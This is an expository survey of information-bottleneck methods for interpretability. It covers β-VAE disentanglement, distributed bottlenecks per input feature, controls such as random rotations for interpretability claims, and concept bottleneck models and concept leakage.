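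A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose that when noise moves the code by a small amount ε, the prediction loss rises by ½ εᵀHε, where the matrix H describes how sensitive the decoder is in each direction. The best noise variance for dimension j is then β/(β + Hⱼⱼ), and the total cost of choosing the noise is

½β Σⱼ ln(1 + Hⱼⱼ/β).

Only the diagonal entries of H appear in the sum, and rotating the latent axes changes them. By Hadamard's inequality, the sum is smallest when H is diagonal. The axes then line up with the decoder's directions of high and low sensitivity.

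Suppose a decoder with two latent dimensions uses only one direction, with sensitivity 99β. If that direction lies along an axis, one dimension needs a variance of 0.01, the other can match the prior, and the loss is 2.30β. If it lies at 45 degrees, both dimensions need a variance of about 0.02, and the loss is 3.92β. With a diagonal encoder, minimizing the loss therefore favors putting one signal on one axis, which is also why some dimensions switch off completely instead of all fading together.

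The preference for particular axes disappears when the decoder is equally sensitive in every direction. In the solution Kudo and colleagues derived for classification, the noise has the same variance in all dimensions, so rotating the whole code leaves the loss unchanged even with a diagonal encoder. Swapping two axes or reversing one never changes the loss, even when the sensitivities differ.

Even when the axes are fixed, they may not match anything a person would name. In a linear VAE, the axes are the principal components of the data. If height and weight are correlated and have the same variance, the principal components are their sum and their difference.

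### The β-VAE as a test

The β-VAE provides a test of these arguments without labels. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the ordinary VAE as a special case of the bottleneck in which Y = X, β = 1 and the prior is fixed. Higgins and colleagues, who proposed the β-VAE in 2017, raised the weight above 1 in the hope that stronger pressure towards a prior with independent dimensions would make each dimension encode a different factor of variation.

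The exact bottleneck objective gives no reason to expect that compression alone will make the latent dimensions meaningful. When the target is the input itself, the objective I(Z;X) − β I(X;Z) reduces to (1 − β) I(X;Z). This weights all information about the input equally, and when β > 1 the optimal code carries none of it. If a β-VAE still encodes information about the input at β = 4, it does so because of the form of its decoder, prior and noise.

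The decoder probably matters most. It usually predicts each pixel separately, given the code. Suppose one random bit appears in n pixels. If the code omits the bit, the decoder loses ln 2 nats on each pixel, or n ln 2 in total. Storing the bit adds at least β ln 2 to the loss and saves n ln 2, so it can only be worthwhile if β is below n. At β = 4, an object's position is easily worth storing because it affects hundreds of pixels, but a fact that appears in only one column of a table is not.

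Burgess and colleagues gave a similar account in 2018, arguing that a code with little capacity first captures whatever improves reconstruction most per nat. When they gradually raised the permitted rate during training on images of simple shapes, the model learned position first, then size, then shape and rotation. This fits the calculation for the diagonal encoder, which can fix the axes only of factors that differ in their value to the decoder. Horizontal and vertical position matter about equally, so the same mechanism would not stop the model from encoding them along rotated axes.

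In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can learn disentangled factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about the model or the data. Their argument extends the rotation to nonlinear recodings. Suppose two factors are independent standard Gaussians, and we rotate each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. Each new variable mixes both factors, yet the new variables are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that first undoes this rotation generates exactly the same data, so we cannot tell from the data which pair is the real one.

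The same group trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, covering the main disentanglement methods of the time. No method was reliably best. The random seed and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of loss, and the group found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

### Adding a penalty for dependence

The framework in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, called bfVAE, combines several of the methods that followed. Its loss is

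reconstruction error + β |KL − C| + γ KL[q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(zₖ)].

The constant C is a target rate that rises from zero during training, as in the work of Burgess and colleagues. In the last term, q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and the penalty is zero when the latent dimensions are independent. With γ = 0 and C = 0, this is the β-VAE loss.

The method moves one latent dimension at a time through a range of values, holding the others fixed, and records how much each reconstructed feature varies. A separation index ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 when one dimension dominates or all dimensions affect the same features, and 1 when each active dimension affects its own set of features. The index can be computed without knowing the true factors. The table compares three of the six models on simulated records with six known factors (FA100), photographs of faces (CelebA) and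 handwritten digits (MNIST).

| Data | Model | Reconstruction error | Active dimensions | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA100 | VAE | 1.35 | 6 | 0.866 |
| FA100 | β-VAE | 0.56 | 9 | 0.252 |
| FA100 | bfVAE | 0.39 | 6 | 0.913 |
| CelebA | VAE | 10.16 | 10 | 0.029 |
| CelebA | β-VAE | 19.58 | 1 | 0 |
| CelebA | bfVAE | 11.07 | 14 | 0.116 |
| MNIST | VAE | 3.28 | 10 | 0.078 |
| MNIST | β-VAE | 5.11 | 14 | 0.053 |
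| MNIST | bfVAE | 3.10 | 7 | 0.184 |

On FA100, the β-VAE reconstructed better than the VAE and used three dimensions too many. Stronger compression should have the opposite effects, so the β-VAE's penalty there was probably weaker than the VAE's. If so, the FA100 result suggests that some compression helps, because the less compressed model had the more entangled code. The β-VAE also scored 0.64, against 0.99 for the VAE, on the metric that Higgins and colleagues had designed for the β-VAE, in which a classifier uses differences between codes to identify which factor stayed fixed. On CelebA, the β-VAE kept a single dimension and its error almost doubled, which looks like too much compression.

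The count of 14 active dimensions on MNIST is suspicious. The β-VAE had the highest error of the six models there, and its error was the same to two decimals in all ten runs, as one would expect if the code had collapsed. The counting procedure splits the dimensions into two groups by KL divergence and counts the higher group as informative, so it would count some dimensions as informative even if the code were empty.

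The penalty for dependence cannot determine the axes if the codes as a whole match the standard Gaussian prior, because independent Gaussian variables with equal variance remain independent after any rotation. It can only help where the distribution of the codes is not Gaussian. On the simulated records, the diagonal encoder may account for much of the alignment between axes and factors, because factors that drive separate sets of columns already act in perpendicular directions.

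On real data, a person has to name the latent dimensions afterwards. For white wine, one bfVAE dimension changed fixed acidity, citric acid and pH together, which a chemist would recognise as acidity. The football data are less convincing because the training set had 102 records with 16 match statistics, and goals scored appeared strongly in two dimensions, which the paper labels match intensity and scoring. On MNIST, moving one dimension turned a slanted 1 into a 3 while also changing the slant and curvature, so the dimension was active but had no single meaning.

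### β-VAEs on tables

If the argument about shared pixels is right, a weight suited to images will be too strong for tabular data, where columns repeat each other less. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, using five kinds of VAE on four tabular datasets and dSprites. They trained each combination from three random starts, which gave 75 models with ten latent dimensions each. They then measured the average change in the output when they moved one latent dimension across its usual range. The table compares the β-VAE at β = 4 with an ordinary VAE.

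| Data | Error, VAE | Error, β-VAE | Effect on output, VAE | Effect on output, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.477 | 0.951 | 0.078 | 0.0003 |
| Credit default | 0.246 | 0.523 | 0.160 | 0.087 |
| Bank marketing | 0.297 | 0.791 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| Wine quality | 0.361 | 0.867 | 0.173 | 0.056 |
| dSprites | 0.246 | 0.260 | 0.168 | 0.133 |

On the census records, the β-VAE's code had collapsed, and moving any latent dimension had almost no effect, 260 times less than in the ordinary VAE. The wine measurements have variance 1, so always outputting the average wine would give an error of about 1. Compared with that baseline, the ordinary VAE explained roughly 64% of the variance and the β-VAE 13%.

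Roy and colleagues attribute the difference between tables and images to redundancy, which fits the calculation above. But they tested only one weight, so their results don't show whether the collapse is gradual or whether a lower β would have worked. The image results are also hard to interpret. If pixels are 0 or 1, a decoder that outputs 0.5 everywhere has an error of 0.25, about the same as the error of all five models on dSprites. Unless the study scaled that error, the image models reconstructed poorly too, and the contrast with tables is weaker than it appears.

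The structure scores gave odd results when the code collapsed. Modularity, which is high when each latent dimension responds to only one group of input features, averaged 0.132 for the β-VAE on tabular data, the highest of the five models. But on dSprites the β-VAE had the lowest score, 0.087. Roy and colleagues suggest that the few surviving dimensions had to take on narrow roles. Another possibility is that tiny, meaningless responses can look specialised because the score divides out their size.

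After correction for multiple comparisons, modularity did not differ significantly between any two models. The study's two disentanglement scores distinguished only one pair of models, which did not include the β-VAE. None of the three scores predicted how well a simple classifier performed on the codes. On tabular data, a β-VAE can therefore score well for structure even when its codes contain almost no information.

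### Priors that put the dimensions in order

An added assumption might determine the axes if compression cannot. *Sparsity-Inducing Categorical Prior Improves Robustness of the Information Bottleneck* (Samaddar, Madireddy and colleagues, 2023) changes the prior of a VIB so that each input uses only as many dimensions as it needs. The encoder outputs a Gaussian code and a probability for each possible number of dimensions, d. The model draws d, keeps the first d values of the code and sets the rest to zero. The rate is then the usual KL divergence, summed over only the dimensions in use, plus a penalty for choosing values of d that are unlikely under the prior. Using fewer dimensions lowers the rate, so training favors using a later dimension only if it improves prediction enough to offset the increase in rate.

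This breaks the rotational symmetry. If some inputs use only the first dimension, a rotation that mixes it with the second would put a non-zero value where the model requires a zero. If every value of d occurs, the only remaining rotations and reflections are those that flip individual axes. But if all inputs use the same d, the first d dimensions can still rotate among themselves, unless a diagonal encoder prevents it.

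Accuracy fell only slightly. The results below use a β chosen for each dataset so that the code held little more than the label information.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered sparse prior | 98.65% | 84.44% | 79.71% |
| Best VIB of fixed size | 98.54% | 83.76% | 79.88% |
| VIB that drops features at random | 98.25% | 85.43% | 79.86% |

On MNIST, about the first 15 dimensions held nearly all the label information, so someone interpreting the model could start with those dimensions. The other models needed close to their full width. In one run, the digits 5 and 8 used clearly different numbers of dimensions from the other digits. But this pattern changed with the random start, so the number of dimensions is not a stable measure of how complex a digit is.

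When Samaddar and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced each dimension, they found no meaningful feature that held across all ten digits. Their prior can make the axes less arbitrary, but it contains no information about what people find meaningful. That information has to come from another source, such as a separate bottleneck for each input feature or human labels for concepts.

### Putting interpretability into the objective

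Ronald Katende has proposed two ways to make such structure measurable. Katende (2025), in *Geometry as a Missing Axis of Representation Quality*, defines the quality of an encoder f as

I(f(X);Y) − β × curvature − γ × intrinsic dimension.

Curvature is the average squared size of the encoder's second derivatives, so it is low when the code changes evenly as the input changes. Intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions that the codes effectively occupy. The training loss adds penalties on curvature and intrinsic dimension to VIB's cross-entropy and KL terms.

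A smooth, low-dimensional code may well be easier to explore, but the penalties do not determine its axes, because rotating the code changes neither the total size of its second derivatives nor the number of dimensions it occupies. The experiments also report a first derivative, which measures how strongly the code responds to the input, instead of the curvature used in the definition. For example, an encoder that multiplies its input by 100 has a very strong response but no curvature.

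Katende tested accuracy with few training labels, over three random starts. With 20% of the labels, the method reached 86.9% on FashionMNIST, against 83.4% for VIB, and 59.3% on CIFAR-10, against 55.3%. On a small table of breast cancer data it matched VIB, and a version without the curvature penalty did better than both. On FashionMNIST, its response to the input was about a fifth of an ordinary network's. These results are useful for learning from few labels, but Katende did not measure whether people could understand the codes better.

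Katende (2025), in *Interpretive Efficiency*, proposes a score rather than a training objective. In its main form, the score is the share of the input's information about the target that a representation keeps, I(Z;Y)/I(X;Y). One axiom requires that two representations score the same if they differ only by an invertible change of coordinates, so scrambling meaningful dimensions in a reversible way doesn't change the score. Another requires that a representation never score below one that can be computed from it, so the raw input always gets the maximum score of 1, however hard it is to interpret.

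The score did not measure even that share reliably. On small images of digits, 16 principal components scored 0.342, although a simple classifier reached 95.1% accuracy from them. With ten roughly equally common classes, that accuracy requires at least 2.0 of the 2.30 nats in the label, so the true share must be at least 0.87. The method estimated information one feature at a time and probably counted the information shared by neighbouring pixels many times, which inflated the reference value for the full image.

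A second test involved telling two frequencies apart in noisy waves. A random projection scored 0.586, but a linear classifier using it was right only 53.4% of the time, close to guessing. The projection may contain information that a linear classifier cannot use, but a person could hardly use it either.

### What would a random network score?

A random projection is a useful baseline for such a test because it shows what a measure returns without any learning. On the digit images, a random projection to 16 dimensions still allowed 85.6% accuracy, so recovering the digit from a trained 16-dimensional code with 85% accuracy does not show that training did anything.

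*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this point about the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect with a language model whose weights were random. Some of the model's internal activations for 300 sentences from film reviews correlated, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance.

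The same thing can easily happen with latent dimensions. Comparing ten dimensions with 40 attributes takes 400 tests, and about 20 will pass at the 5% level by chance. Correcting for multiple tests solves that problem, but it does not show that a genuine correlation came from training, because an untrained encoder also preserves much of its input, including whatever correlates with the attribute.

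For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the complete analysis on systems that lack the supposed mechanism. Each kind of control tests a different claim about a bottleneck:

| Control | What a better score for the real model supports |
|---|---|
| Same network with random weights | Training produced the structure |
| Same network trained on shuffled labels | The structure depends on the target |
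| Trained code after a random rotation | The individual axes matter |

The random rotation is the best test for this question because it changes only the axes, preserving all the information in the code and every distance between codes. If a disentanglement score or a set of names suggested by traversals works equally well on rotated codes, it is not evidence that the original dimensions have a meaning. The test needs no retraining. If the real axes score higher than all of 20 random rotations, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

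In a related control, Roy and colleagues assigned input features to groups at random. Meaningful groups gave an average modularity of 0.099 and random groups 0.080. Meaningful groups scored higher on every dataset, so there was some real structure, but about four-fifths of their score did not depend on what the groups meant.

Better statistics cannot single out one explanation when several fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability and advises researchers to report all the equally good explanations instead of picking one. For a VIB code that can be rotated freely, researchers would describe what every rotation preserves, such as which inputs lie close together, which classes overlap and how many dimensions the codes occupy.

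## What is gained by giving each input feature its own bottleneck?

A single bottleneck leaves the axes of the code arbitrary and hides which input features the code's information came from. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, object that such a code can be any black-box function of the input. With hospital records, for example, the encoder could mix age, temperature and blood tests in a complicated way before the bottleneck. The rate would then show how much information got through, but not which measurements it came from.

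Murphy and Bassett (2024), in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, illustrate the problem with two random bits and a target that is 1 when the bits differ, the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. An ordinary encoder receives both bits, so it can compute the target and pass on only the result. The code then holds one bit of information about the input and one bit about the target. No code can do better, but this one reveals nothing about how the two input bits determine the target.

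### A separate penalty for each feature

The distributed information bottleneck gives each feature xᵢ its own encoder, its own noisy code zᵢ and its own KL penalty. A further network receives all the codes and predicts the target. With m features, training minimises

J = E[−ln q(y|z₁, …, zₘ)] + β Σᵢ KL[p(zᵢ|xᵢ) ‖ r(zᵢ)].

Each encoder sees only one feature, so features can interact only after the bottlenecks. The objective places no limit on how complex the encoders or the final network can be. Estella Aguerri and Zaidi studied this objective in 2018 for a communication problem in which several sources, such as video cameras, compress their signals separately and a central decoder combines them. Murphy and Bassett treated the columns of a dataset as the sources.

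When each input feature has its own bottleneck, every code has a label before training begins: the name of its column. Rotations can no longer mix two features, only the dimensions of one feature's code. The label is only as helpful as the column, so "hour of the day" is much more useful to a reader than "pixel 412".

In the XOR example, each encoder receives only its own bit, so neither can compute the XOR before compressing. A perfect prediction now takes one bit from each input, two in total. If each code passes on only half a bit, by flipping its input 11% of the time, the two codes together carry one bit, but the prediction is wrong about 20% of the time and carries only 0.29 bits about the target. When information about the target rises this slowly at first, it indicates that the inputs matter mainly in combination.

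As with a single bottleneck and noise-free labels, keeping part of the information is never better under the exact objective than keeping either none or the full two bits. Training still passed through intermediate amounts, probably because of the Gaussian rate or because β was rising during the run.

Murphy and Bassett obtain all their models from one such run. On tabular data, β starts at 0.00002, where the penalty is negligible, and rises on a logarithmic scale to 2. The network first learns the relationship with almost all the information available, then loses information until none is left. Recording each feature's KL divergence during the run shows which features the predictions depend on at each level of compression. A run took a couple of minutes on the smallest problems and about two hours on the largest, on one consumer graphics card.

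Each point on the resulting frontier comes from a network whose bottleneck weight β is still changing, not from a model trained to convergence at that β. This seems harmless at least for a small logic circuit, where Murphy and Bassett found that the results hardly changed as long as the sweep lasted about 50,000 steps or more.

### Which values can the model still tell apart?

The KL divergence shows how much information a feature contributes. To see what that information is, Murphy and Bassett compare the codes for every pair of values the feature can take. They use the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two distributions:

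BC(a, b) = ∫ √[p(z|a) p(z|b)] dz.

The Bhattacharyya coefficient of two distributions is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. For two Gaussian codes with equal noise, it equals exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The coefficient is 0.61 for codes two standard deviations apart and 0.01 for codes six apart. A distinguishability matrix is a grid of these coefficients, with one row and one column for each value of the input feature.

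Codes that carry the same amount of information about a feature can produce very different matrices. For example, a feature might have four equally likely values, a, b, c and d. A hard grouping that puts a with b and c with d carries one bit about the feature. A soft grouping could use four symbols arranged in a ring, with each value producing one of two neighbouring symbols at random: a gives 1 or 2, b gives 2 or 3, c gives 3 or 4, and d gives 4 or 1. Each symbol narrows four possibilities to two, so this code also carries exactly one bit.

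| Pair of values | Overlap, hard grouping | Overlap, soft grouping |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 0.5 |
| b and c | 0 | 0.5 |
| c and d | 1 | 0.5 |
| d and a | 0 | 0.5 |
| a and c | 0 | 0 |
| b and d | 0 | 0 |

The hard code records the answer to a yes-or-no question about the feature. The soft code can't be described that way, so Murphy and Bassett treat the matrix itself as the explanation. One real example is Bikeshare, a dataset for predicting how many bicycles people rent from 12 facts about the date, time and weather. The code for the day of the week mainly separated weekends from weekdays, but it also kept some days partly distinct from others.

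### Accuracy on tabular data

People usually make a model of tabular data readable by restricting how features combine. In an additive model, the prediction is a sum of one curve per feature, so a person can look at each curve separately. A less strict version adds terms for pairs of features. The table compares both additive models with the distributed bottleneck, LassoNet (a neural network that gradually drops whole features), and NODE, an unrestricted model.

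| Model | Bikeshare, error | Wine quality, error | MIMIC-II, AUC | MIMIC-III, AUC | Microsoft, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | 99.9 | 0.71 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 0.591 |
| NODE, additive | 100.7 | 0.71 | 83.2% | 81.4% | 0.582 |
| NODE, with pairs | 49.8 | 0.67 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 0.562 |
| LassoNet | 46.0 | 0.68 | 83.4% | 79.4% | 0.567 |
| NODE, unrestricted | 36.2 | 0.64 | 84.3% | 82.8% | 0.557 |
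| Distributed bottleneck | 38.0 | 0.62 | 84.9% | 80.2% | 0.579 |

The two MIMIC datasets contain hospital records, and the Microsoft data are about ranking search results. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a patient who died, above a random negative one.

Murphy and Bassett claim that the method gains interpretability without sacrificing accuracy. The Bikeshare results support this claim, since the bottleneck model's error is close to the unrestricted model's and far below that of the additive models. The bottleneck model also had the lowest error on the wine data. It led on MIMIC-II too, but by less than the variation between runs. On MIMIC-III it did worse than both additive models, even though it can represent everything they can. On the Microsoft data it beat the additive models, except the one with pairwise terms.

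They call these results "middling" and argue that at very low β the method could in principle match any black-box model. The architecture can represent such a solution, but training may not find it. The bottlenecks may not fully explain the middling result on MIMIC-III, because LassoNet scored even lower with hidden layers the same size as those of the network that combined the codes.

The comparison also leaves out how much information each model used. On Bikeshare, a total rate of about four bits was enough to match the additive models' error of about 100, but reaching 38.0 took more information. The four-bit version, which is easiest to study, therefore has more than two and a half times the error of the most accurate version.

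### From two bits to sixteen

The Bikeshare model at two bits used most of its information to divide the day into three parts: commuting periods, the middle of the night and everything else. It used a little more to separate hot from cold apparent temperatures. It used no information about the season or whether it was a working day.

At four bits, the model also used whether it was a working day, and its code for the hour separated the morning commute from the evening one. At eight and sixteen bits, it used almost all the information in the hour, made finer distinctions of temperature, and separated winter from the warmer seasons. A reader can follow these stages from a rough account to a more detailed one, and Murphy and Bassett consider this gradual build-up central to the method's interpretability.

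LassoNet adds information in coarser steps because it can only include or exclude a whole feature. On Bikeshare, its predictions improved only after it had included several features. The bottleneck could instead encode coarse information about the hour first and add detail later.

Some datasets require information from many features at once for good predictions. This was true of MIMIC-II, which has 17 patient measurements, and of a dataset used to classify mice into eight classes from the levels of 77 proteins. A reader then has dozens of small codes to examine, and the final network can combine them in any way.

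The main gap in the explanation is how that final network uses the information it receives. The matrix for the hour shows that the model treats the morning and evening commutes differently, but not which of them raises the prediction, or by how much. An additive model shows both directly. Murphy and Bassett accept this limitation and describe it as a trade-off for allowing a more complex model.

They also warn that the matrices are easy to over-interpret. In a soft code, one bit isn't the answer to a single question, though people tend to imagine it that way. And a distinction between two values in the matrix doesn't show how changing one to the other would affect the output, because the prediction might depend on that distinction only when some other feature has an unusual value.

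The opposite inference is much safer, because if two values have identical codes, the final network receives the same distribution of inputs for both, and swapping them cannot change the distribution of predictions. The matrices are therefore better evidence of which differences between values the model discards than of how it uses the differences it keeps.

Additive models also have problems. On Bikeshare, the neural additive model gave contradictory curves for temperature and apparent temperature. Murphy and Bassett attribute this to interactions the model could not represent. It may also have happened because the two features are closely related, so an additive model can raise one curve and lower the other with little effect on the total. Murphy and Bassett recommend combining the approaches, for example using the bottleneck to find a small set of features and then fitting a model whose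 effects people can read.

### Circuits and glass

Scientists often have many measurements of a system and want to know which matter for its behaviour. In *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, Murphy and Bassett (2022) first tested the method on a logic circuit with ten binary inputs and one binary output. The results can be checked exactly because the circuit is small enough to calculate how much information each of the 1,024 possible subsets of inputs carries about the output.

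As β rose, the network discarded inputs in groups, and the last input left was the one that passed through the fewest gates before the output. Every subset it used during the sweep was the most informative of its size. In the 2024 paper, a similar sweep found a majority of the most informative subsets, so the search is good but can miss some.

The same paper compared the method with Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit among inputs by averaging over all combinations. On six smaller circuits, both methods ranked the inputs in the same order, but the shape of the bottleneck's curves gave additional information. For example, three inputs to a chain of XOR gates have equal Shapley values, as would the inputs to many other circuits, but the slow growth in predictive information showed that no input was useful without the others.

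A harder problem involved simulated glass, a solid whose particles have no regular arrangement. When a force shears the glass, small regions suddenly rearrange. The task was to predict whether a rearrangement was about to start at a given point, based on the particles around it. The input was 100 numbers, the densities of small and large particles in each of 50 rings around the point.

| Preparation of the glass | Accuracy with one bit | Accuracy with twenty bits |
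|---|---|---|
| Slow cooling | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| Fast cooling | 69.5% | 85.4% |

At about twenty bits, Murphy and Bassett's bottleneck model matched the accuracy of a support vector machine, here a linear classifier that used all 100 densities at full precision. The two methods broadly agreed about which rings mattered, but the bottleneck also showed which distinctions within each ring the prediction used. For slow-cooled glass, the most useful single bit came mainly from two densities near the centre, one for each particle size. The code for each density worked roughly as a threshold, making values below a cutoff indistinguishable from one another but partly distinguishable from values above it. For fast-cooled glass at twenty bits, one code in effect gave the number of small particles in a ring.

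A physicist can name and check a threshold or a count. The cutoffs also fell where the densities before a rearrangement separated from the others, so the codes matched a visible pattern in the data.

In the 2022 experiments on the same kind of glass, a single density was enough to predict rearrangement with almost 85% accuracy in slow-cooled glass, but no single density worked comparably well in fast-cooled glass. The 85% is consistent with the 71.8% in the table because one continuous density can carry more than one bit. Murphy and Bassett conclude that structure predicts rearrangement more simply in slow-cooled glass.

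### The choice of features

The explanation depends on what the researcher chooses to count as a feature. Murphy and Bassett showed this with a network that predicted colour from position in the *Mona Lisa*. When the features were the horizontal and vertical coordinates, compression turned the picture into coarse rectangular blocks, and the network discarded the horizontal coordinate before the vertical one. When the features were positions along six different axes, the network eventually relied on two of them and the blocks became diamonds. With a single bottleneck for the whole position, the encoder could convert position to colour before the bottleneck, so compression only made the colours less accurate.

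All these versions describe the same painting, so neither the rectangles nor the diamonds are a property of the painting itself. Murphy and Bassett list this freedom in choosing a description as a limitation that calls for knowledge of the subject. They also note that the encoders and the final network remain opaque, and that the variational loss does not guarantee the best possible codes.

One check is to repeat the analysis with different features. For the glass, the 2024 paper replaced the ring densities with the position and type of each particle. One encoder compressed every small particle, and another compressed every large one. This design did not favour rings, yet most of the information still came from particles at certain distances from the centre, and almost none concerned their direction. The importance of distance is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of measuring densities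 in rings.

### When features share information

The sum in the loss counts a fact twice if it appears in two features. In *Surveying the space of descriptions of a composite system with machine learning*, Murphy, Zhang and Bassett (2024) use the exact relation

Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Zᵢ) = I(X;Z) + total correlation of the codes,

where the total correlation measures how far the codes are from being independent. Suppose two columns are copies of the same useful bit. In the exact objective, using both adds 2β to the loss and using one adds β, while the prediction is equally good. Training should drop one of them, but nothing determines which.

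In *Which bits went where?*, Murphy, Yin and Bassett (2024) used time series to look for the information that one set of processes passes to another. In one artificial network, a process stored a copy of its neighbour's previous state. Half of the training runs located the information in the original process, and the other half located it in the copy, one time step later. A single run would have shown only one of these two equally good answers.

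Recordings from mice showed a similar effect, though the correct answer there is not known. On its own, pupil size was the second most informative behaviour for predicting activity in one brain region. When the model was also given facial movement and running on a wheel, pupil size contributed the least of the three, which suggests that the other two already carried most of the information in pupil size.

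A feature that receives no information may be redundant rather than irrelevant. In Bikeshare, a low allocation to temperature would not show that temperature is irrelevant to rentals, because apparent temperature carries much of the same information. Training from several random starts, or retraining without the feature that received more information, would help distinguish the two cases.

Separate bottlenecks can also be used to study how features share information. In their survey of descriptions, Murphy and colleagues dropped the prediction target and looked for codes that were as redundant as possible, or as synergistic as possible, meaning that information emerges only when the codes are combined. One test used 4×4 sudoku boards, of which 288 are valid. They converted each soft code into a hard grouping of the four digits to make it readable. There are about 10¹⁸ ways to choose such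 groupings for all 16 squares, too many to check by hand, but each optimisation took only a few minutes.

The redundant solutions were easy to understand. In one, every square's code separated a single digit from the other three. Murphy and colleagues found the synergistic solutions, which formed intricate patterns across the board, harder to understand. Some relationships remain hard to understand because they involve many parts at once. Opaque features and soft codes cannot explain the difficulty here, since each code had a known source and a simple grouping.

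### Bottlenecks inside a network

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, applied the same idea to the internal parts of an image classifier. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and its attention heads are the only components that move information between them. Murphy put a bottleneck on each of the 36 heads in a small transformer and trained it on 100 classes from ImageNet. The network was 69.2% accurate without attention and 78.2% accurate in its usual form.

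One head was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, 14 at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01. Heads can stay active above β = 1, the limit for the exact problem, because a message of one nat can lower the prediction loss by more than one nat. This is possible because the rest of the network cannot compare patches.

Attention heads, unlike table columns, have no names, so Murphy had to work out what the first head did. The patches that used it most seemed to belong to repeated patterns. To test this, Murphy chose a patch in each of 1,024 images and pasted copies of it elsewhere in the same image. The head's code moved further as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64, while one head in the β = 4 model showed no consistent response. Models from all three random starts at β = 10 had a head that seemed to respond to repetition, so this result looks more stable than the choice between duplicate time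 series.

This is stronger evidence than a matrix alone because it comes from changing the input and measuring the response. But it is evidence only about the head's message, not about how the classifier uses it.

The gap between readable and accurate models was wide here too. At about one nat for every ten patches, accuracy was 1 to 2 percentage points higher than without attention. At about one nat per patch, it was roughly 2 points higher again, but about 5 points below that of the usual transformer. Even at β = 0, the model with bottlenecks was about a point less accurate than the usual transformer. Unlike the tabular experiments, this one required training a separate model for each value of β, with 1,000 passes through the data each time.

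Murphy also checked whether the heads in a strongly compressed model reappear in a less compressed one. The repetition signal reappeared in weaker form at β = 4 and β = 1. But Murphy found few strong matches between the four active heads at β = 4 and the 14 at β = 1, so most of what someone learns about the simpler model may not apply to the more accurate one.

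## Does a bottleneck make human-named concepts more reliable?

The attention heads in the last example had no names, so Murphy had to work out what one of them did from the patches that used it. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts human-labelled concepts such as "black wings", and a second part predicts the class from those concepts. Every latent dimension therefore has an intended meaning before training begins.

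Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* on knee X-rays and on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For CUB they used 112 yes-or-no attributes, assigned by species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows count as black-winged. An ordinary network identified 82.5% of the test birds. A concept model identified 80.1% when they trained both parts jointly, so that classification errors could also change the concepts, and 76.0% when they trained the parts independently, with the second part learning from the true concepts. On the X-rays, the joint model graded arthritis slightly more accurately than the ordinary network.

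The main attraction of a bottleneck made of human-named concepts is test-time intervention, in which a person corrects a concept the model got wrong, for example when it mistakes an artefact for a bone spur. Koh and colleagues took high concept accuracy as a sign that such corrections would work, but later experiments showed that high accuracy isn't enough to ensure this.

### How a correct concept can carry hidden information

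A soft concept model passes on a probability or a raw score, while a hard one passes on only yes or no. Suppose a soft model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.90 for ravens and 0.97 for crows. Both values round to a correct yes, but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart, which is called concept leakage. Someone who corrects a raven's value to 1 may then cause the model to classify it as a crow. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives another example, in which a model stores the name of a basketball team in its value for "young" because the team helps it predict "male".

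Parisini and colleagues show that accuracy is a poor measure of how reliable a model's concepts are. They trained two soft models on images of simple 3D shapes, giving the concept loss ten times more weight in one than in the other. Both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with the more heavily weighted concept loss lost no accuracy, while the other lost 67 percentage points. They trace leakage to weak concept supervision, missing concepts, concept values that can hold more information than their labels, and a second part of the model that is too simple for the task.

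Their main leakage score, for a concept with true value c and predicted value ĉ, is

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ;Y) − I(c;Y)] / H(Y)).

With 200 equally common species, H(Y) is 7.64 bits. The true value of an attribute shared by half of the species supplies 1 bit about the species. If the model's value for that attribute sorts the species into four equal groups, it supplies 2 bits, and the extra bit gives a score of 1/7.64 = 0.13.

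*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) instead uses I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information the predicted concepts add about the label once all the true concepts are known. The two measures can give very different results. On the standard version of CUB, the true attributes identify the species, so this measure must be almost zero whatever extra information the predicted concepts carry. The earlier measure still detects leakage when the value for "black wings" also encodes the beak.

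Many papers use two older scores. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) uses small networks to predict each true concept from the model's value for a different concept, then compares the results with predictions from the true values. The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) measures how well groups of supposedly unrelated dimensions can predict a concept. Parisini and colleagues found the OIS well above zero for hard, independently trained models, which by construction cannot leak. On CUB, its correlation with the accuracy lost under intervention was 0.44, compared with 0.72 for their own score. The OIS also squares the differences, so it rises even when a concept value predicts the other concepts less well than it should.

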